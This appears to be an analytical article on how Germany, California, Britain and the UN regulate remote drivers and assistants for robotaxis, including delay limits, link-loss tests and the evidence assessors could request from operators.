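California now requires robotaxi companies to answer calls from police officers and firefighters within 30 seconds. During the December 2025 blackout, one caller to Waymo waited nearly an hour. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the limit on 28 April 2026 as part of a larger set of rules, which it summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

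To find out whether the remote operator is a backup for the car, a regulator has to check how much delay the rules allow, whether anyone has tested what the car does when the link drops, what the operator must be able to see, and whether the company must show that the operator could still help if the car had a fault. A quick answer on the phone helps once a car is already stuck, but it doesn't show that the operator is a backup.

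| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Delay | Link loss | Operator's view | Independence from the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ordinance on remote driving | In force until November 2030 | 0.2 seconds in total, or the car must slow down | Car must stop by itself, and an authority checks this on site | 210 degrees ahead, plus rear and side views and sound | No requirement |
| California DMV regulations | Adopted, with some parts still being phased in | No limit in the DMV's summary | No test in the summary | No standard in the summary | Depends on the company's safety case |
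| British Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 | No limit in the Act | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Awaiting acceptance by member countries | Not settled for remote assistance | Not settled for remote assistance | Not settled for remote assistance | Not settled for remote assistance |

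### Germany's limits on remote driving

Germany's rules answer most of these questions, but they cover only remote driving. The federal transport ministry's ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a guide from the law firm CMS, describes it as a five-year framework for trials. The person at the controls is legally the driver and may drive only one vehicle at a time. They must be in Germany, be at least 21, and have held a European licence for three years. Waymo's staff in the Philippines could not do this job, although Waymo says they never drive.

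The ordinance adds two delays together, the time from the camera to the operator's screen and the time from the operator's controls to the car's steering and brakes. The total may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the car slows down. Above that limit, the workstation must warn the driver and calculate a lower speed, at which the car travels no farther during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds:

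new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ total delay in seconds

A car going 50 km/h (31 mph) with a delay of 0.25 seconds must slow to 40 km/h. With the 0.38-second round trip that Motional reported, it would have to slow to 26 km/h. Lowering the speed as the delay grows avoids the problem with a single cut-off for every speed.

If the delay is still too long when the car reaches the lower speed, the ordinance also requires a new calculation starting from that speed. With a 0.25-second delay, the speed limit falls from 40 km/h to 32, then to about 26, and so on. Read literally, the rule would gradually bring a car almost to a standstill if its delay stayed even slightly over the delay limit. Testouri and colleagues' remotely driven Kia would have exceeded that limit on video alone, which took 202 milliseconds to reach the screen.

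If the vehicle loses a necessary connection, it must detect the loss by itself and reach a minimal risk condition without endangering other road users. Remote driving may resume only after someone has found and fixed the cause. Companies must submit a map of network coverage and available bandwidth along their routes. The local authority must closely examine tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings, and check the car's stop under real conditions in the area where it will operate.

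The ordinance requires the remote driver to have a forward view of 210 degrees, wider than a single camera normally provides. The picture must be good enough to identify moving and stationary objects clearly, even in the dark. The workstation must play sound from around the car in a way that helps the driver locate its source, and the sound must be impossible to switch off. One of the remote workers in the Cruise crash remembered hearing the bumps. The ordinance does not require a view of the space under the car, where the woman in that crash was.

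Remotely driven vehicles must also have automatic emergency braking, which would work without waiting for the data link. Tesla did not list this among the safeguards for its remote driving. Emergency braking might not have prevented Tesla's collisions, since manufacturers design these systems mainly to detect vehicles and people, and four of the five cars hit something else.

Two gaps matter for judging independence. When an authority decides whether an area is suitable for remote driving, it disregards problems that would appear only in exceptional circumstances or through force majeure. A blackout that knocks out traffic lights and mobile masts together would probably qualify, so the check can leave out the events in which the car and its operator are most likely to fail together. The ordinance requires redundant data transmission but not separate masts or servers, so two carriers with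 antennas on the same mast may be enough.

The rules address shared failures inside the vehicle by requiring that emergency braking not be functionally identical to the system that brings the car to a minimal risk condition. No similar rule covers the remote driver, who can depend on the same cameras and modem as the onboard systems.

A robotaxi that drives itself falls under a different German law, the Road Traffic Act. According to the text published by the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), each driverless vehicle has a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres for it. May Mobility's operators do a similar job when they approve a manoeuvre outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. The 0.2-second limit and the 210-degree view do not apply to technical supervisors, even though a wrong approval can also put a stopped car in danger.

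Germany's most useful contribution may be its reporting rules. Companies must record the delay throughout every remote drive. If the connection breaks, or the car nearly crashes or starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, they must save the data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after the event and immediately send it to the federal vehicle authority. Each company must also fund independent research into, among other things, whether the ordinance's requirements make sense. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so evidence for or against the 0.2-second limit will take a few years.

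### California's new rules

California's rules used to define a single role, "remote operator". The marked-up draft of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still shows the old definition, which described a licensed person who monitors the car and can speak to its occupants over a communication link. The new rules separate remote drivers from remote assistants, and the assistant's definition does not include monitoring the car. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department matched both definitions to SAE's J3016 after companies complained that its proposals did not fit industry standards.

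The California DMV now sets licensing and training standards for remote staff. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the testing rules' requirements for remote drivers and assistants to cars in commercial service. California's 2018 rules for driverless testing already required companies to certify that they would continuously monitor the link to each car. A company that does so has a record of how often its cars lose contact, and an assessor should see that record.

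The state's strictest time limits concern emergencies. Under provisions that took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, local officials can declare an area off limits to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Such an order would have given the city a stronger tool in December 2025, when a Waymo car on Grant Avenue was keeping a fire truck from a fire and the city texted the chief executive.

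A company's order to leave or avoid an area reaches its cars over the same link they use for everything else. After industry comments, the DMV changed the definition so that a company must "issue direction" to its cars to leave or avoid the area. A company could therefore send the instruction within two minutes while some of its cars stayed where they were because they had no connection. The DMV may still penalise the company if cars stay, since it says that cars already inside must leave and that violations can lead to restrictions or suspension. An instruction also can't free a car that has no route out, and the new requirement to give first responders access to a manual override is more useful in that case.

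California also dropped its "disengagement" reports, which counted every time autonomous mode switched off, because the DMV concluded that they revealed little about safety. Companies now report system failures, hard braking, miles driven and immobilisations, which are cases where a driverless car gets stuck. A system failure counts only if a test driver takes over because of it, so an ordinary question to a remote assistant would not be included. The DMV's summary doesn't list help requests among the new measures either, so a regulator might not learn how often cars request remote help.

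The immobilisation reports are still an improvement. The DMV's definition of manual intervention includes a person driving the car away and, for vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, help from a remote driver. Together with the mileage figures, the reports would allow a comparison of companies' rescues per mile, if the companies record the events in the same way.

To get a permit for commercial service, a company must describe its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that its vehicles are safe enough. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the description. It doesn't require companies to submit all the underlying evidence, and it doesn't prescribe a standard, reasoning that no single one exists. Whether a company has to prove that its operators are an independent backup therefore depends on whether its safety case relies on them and whether the reviewer asks.

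The DMV can now also limit the size of a company's fleet if public safety requires it. This power lets the DMV cut back a fleet that has already become a problem, whereas Cummings and Koopman wanted companies to need further permits as their fleets grew. The new rules don't change the state utilities commission's own requirements for robotaxi services, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

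### Britain, the United Nations and the industry

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company therefore can't get a car approved as self-driving if the car's safety depends on someone ready to press a stop button. The Act gives no safety credit for a person who watches the car, but it doesn't specify how much credit a company can claim for a person who answers questions.

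The Act provides for licensed operators who must detect and deal with problems during trips with no responsible person on board. It leaves the details, including any limit on delay, to regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so British rules on remote assistance could still include the tests that other countries have left out.

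The United Nations has made more progress on rules for automated driving in general than on rules for remote help. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the vote was on 24 June and that manufacturers will need a safety case and a company-wide safety management system.

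The regulation is not yet binding. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July. It will count as adopted unless enough member countries object within six months of the notice, so the earliest it could be adopted is late January 2027. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement behind the regulation, so the regulation would not bind Waymo, Tesla or Zoox in American cities.

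The regulation also has little on remote operators. In April WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, pointed out that the draft used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only "remote termination", according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). WMG asked the drafters to distinguish between remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, and to state which of these the regulation covers. The working group has since listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. Until a later version addresses it, two manufacturers could use the same word in their safety cases for jobs with very different effects on risk.

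The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 industry best practice gives companies shared definitions, but it is voluntary. Meeting its definition of remote assistance depends on what staff are allowed to do, so a company could conform even if its operators answered badly or were unreachable in a blackout.

### What the Waymo audit can show

The same weakness affects the 2025 TÜV SÜD audit that Waymo cited to Senator Markey. According to Waymo, the auditors checked, among other things, whether its staff actually provided remote assistance rather than driving the cars remotely. That check is somewhat useful, because a company could call its staff assistants even if they were steering cars over a slow connection.

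It would not have caught the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, because a remote assistant is supposed to answer factual questions without steering.

We can't tell from Waymo's description whether the auditors checked a sample of answers for correctness, cut a car's connection to see how it responded, or observed the control rooms under heavy load. The letter that cites the audit also leaves out how often the cars request help. An independent body reviewed the programme and approved of how Waymo classifies the work, but that is weak evidence of how well the work protects anyone.

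### What Markey's inquiry found

The main finding from Senator Edward J. Markey's office is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. His staff argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It might, but cautious software also requests help more often, sometimes unnecessarily.

The cars pull over when they lose contact with their operators. The office also treated this as an admission that the cars depend on those operators, while Germany's ordinance requires it as a safety feature. Both readings are reasonable, because stopping keeps a car from driving on without help and also shows that its designers expected it to need help. It would be more useful to know how often these stops happen and where the cars end up.

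Waymo was the only company to use overseas staff or to have a large share of remote workers without an American licence. Its staff in the Philippines hold local licences. Motional had a few workers who couldn't get a licence because of physical disabilities. The report does not compare the answers of licensed and unlicensed staff, so it can't show how much the difference matters. A local licence may be enough to judge whether a lorry is parked, but American rules on school buses are less familiar abroad.

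When it published the report on 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) urged the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, and promised a bill soon. The bill would set standards for where operators work, how much delay is acceptable, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. It is unclear whether Markey has introduced it since. Such standards would fill part of the federal gap, but the announcement does not mention a test of link loss, the operator's view, or shared failures. A company could therefore meet all four standards and still have one power cut disable both its cars and its operators.

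### What an assessor should request

No regulator described here publishes the numbers needed to decide how much safety credit to give a remote operator. An assessor, such as a regulator, insurer or city, could ask a company for them directly.

| Evidence | Fault it measures | Detail to insist on |
|---|---|---|
| Help requests per mile | Mistakes that prompt no question, and demand on staff | Separate figures for each type of question, and for questions where the car would have gone ahead anyway |
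| Share of answers later judged wrong | An operator releasing a car that had stopped correctly | A random sample, checked against the full recording or an outside camera |
| Time without a usable link | A link too slow or too broken for help | The age of the picture, second by second, on both carriers |
| Longest wait in a city-wide event | Too few operators for the number of cars | The slowest answer, with the emergency hotline included |
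| Stops cleared by hand | A car stranded where nobody can help it remotely | Who moved the car, and how long it blocked a lane |

Requests per mile can fall because the software fails to flag more of its own errors. In the earlier example, the software flagged 60 of its 100 perception errors, and no operator would see the other 40. If a new version makes 80 errors and flags 20, requests prompted by errors fall by two-thirds, but the number of errors that nobody checks rises from 40 to 60. An assessor therefore needs the company to search recordings for errors the software did not flag and report them alongside the requests.

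A single error rate for all answers can hide a high error rate on one type of question. If operators answer 9,900 questions about cones and parked vehicles and get 90 wrong, and answer 100 questions about school buses and get 10 wrong, the overall error rate is 1%, but the rate for school buses is 10%. A wrong answer about a school bus can send a car past children.

A link's average availability doesn't show whether cars lost contact separately or all at once. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day could have a usable link 99.9% of the time and still spend 36 car-hours a day without one, or 1,080 over a 30-day month. Those hours could consist of gaps lasting a few seconds each, which would rarely matter, or of 1,000 cars losing contact for just over an hour on one night. The assessor should ask for the largest number of cars out of contact at the same moment, and how many of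 them were waiting for an answer.

An average response time also doesn't show the longest waits. If operators answer 990 requests in 10 seconds each and the last 10 in half an hour each, the average is about 28 seconds, and a company could truthfully say that it answers within seconds. Waymo could report its longest wait on 20 December 2025 from its own logs. A company that has never had such an evening could report the slowest answer from a drill.

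The number of stopped cars that someone had to move in person is the hardest of these figures to hide, because a tow truck or police officer has to come to the scene. A company could still lower that number by leaving cars where they are until the network recovers, so the time cars spend blocking a lane matters just as much.
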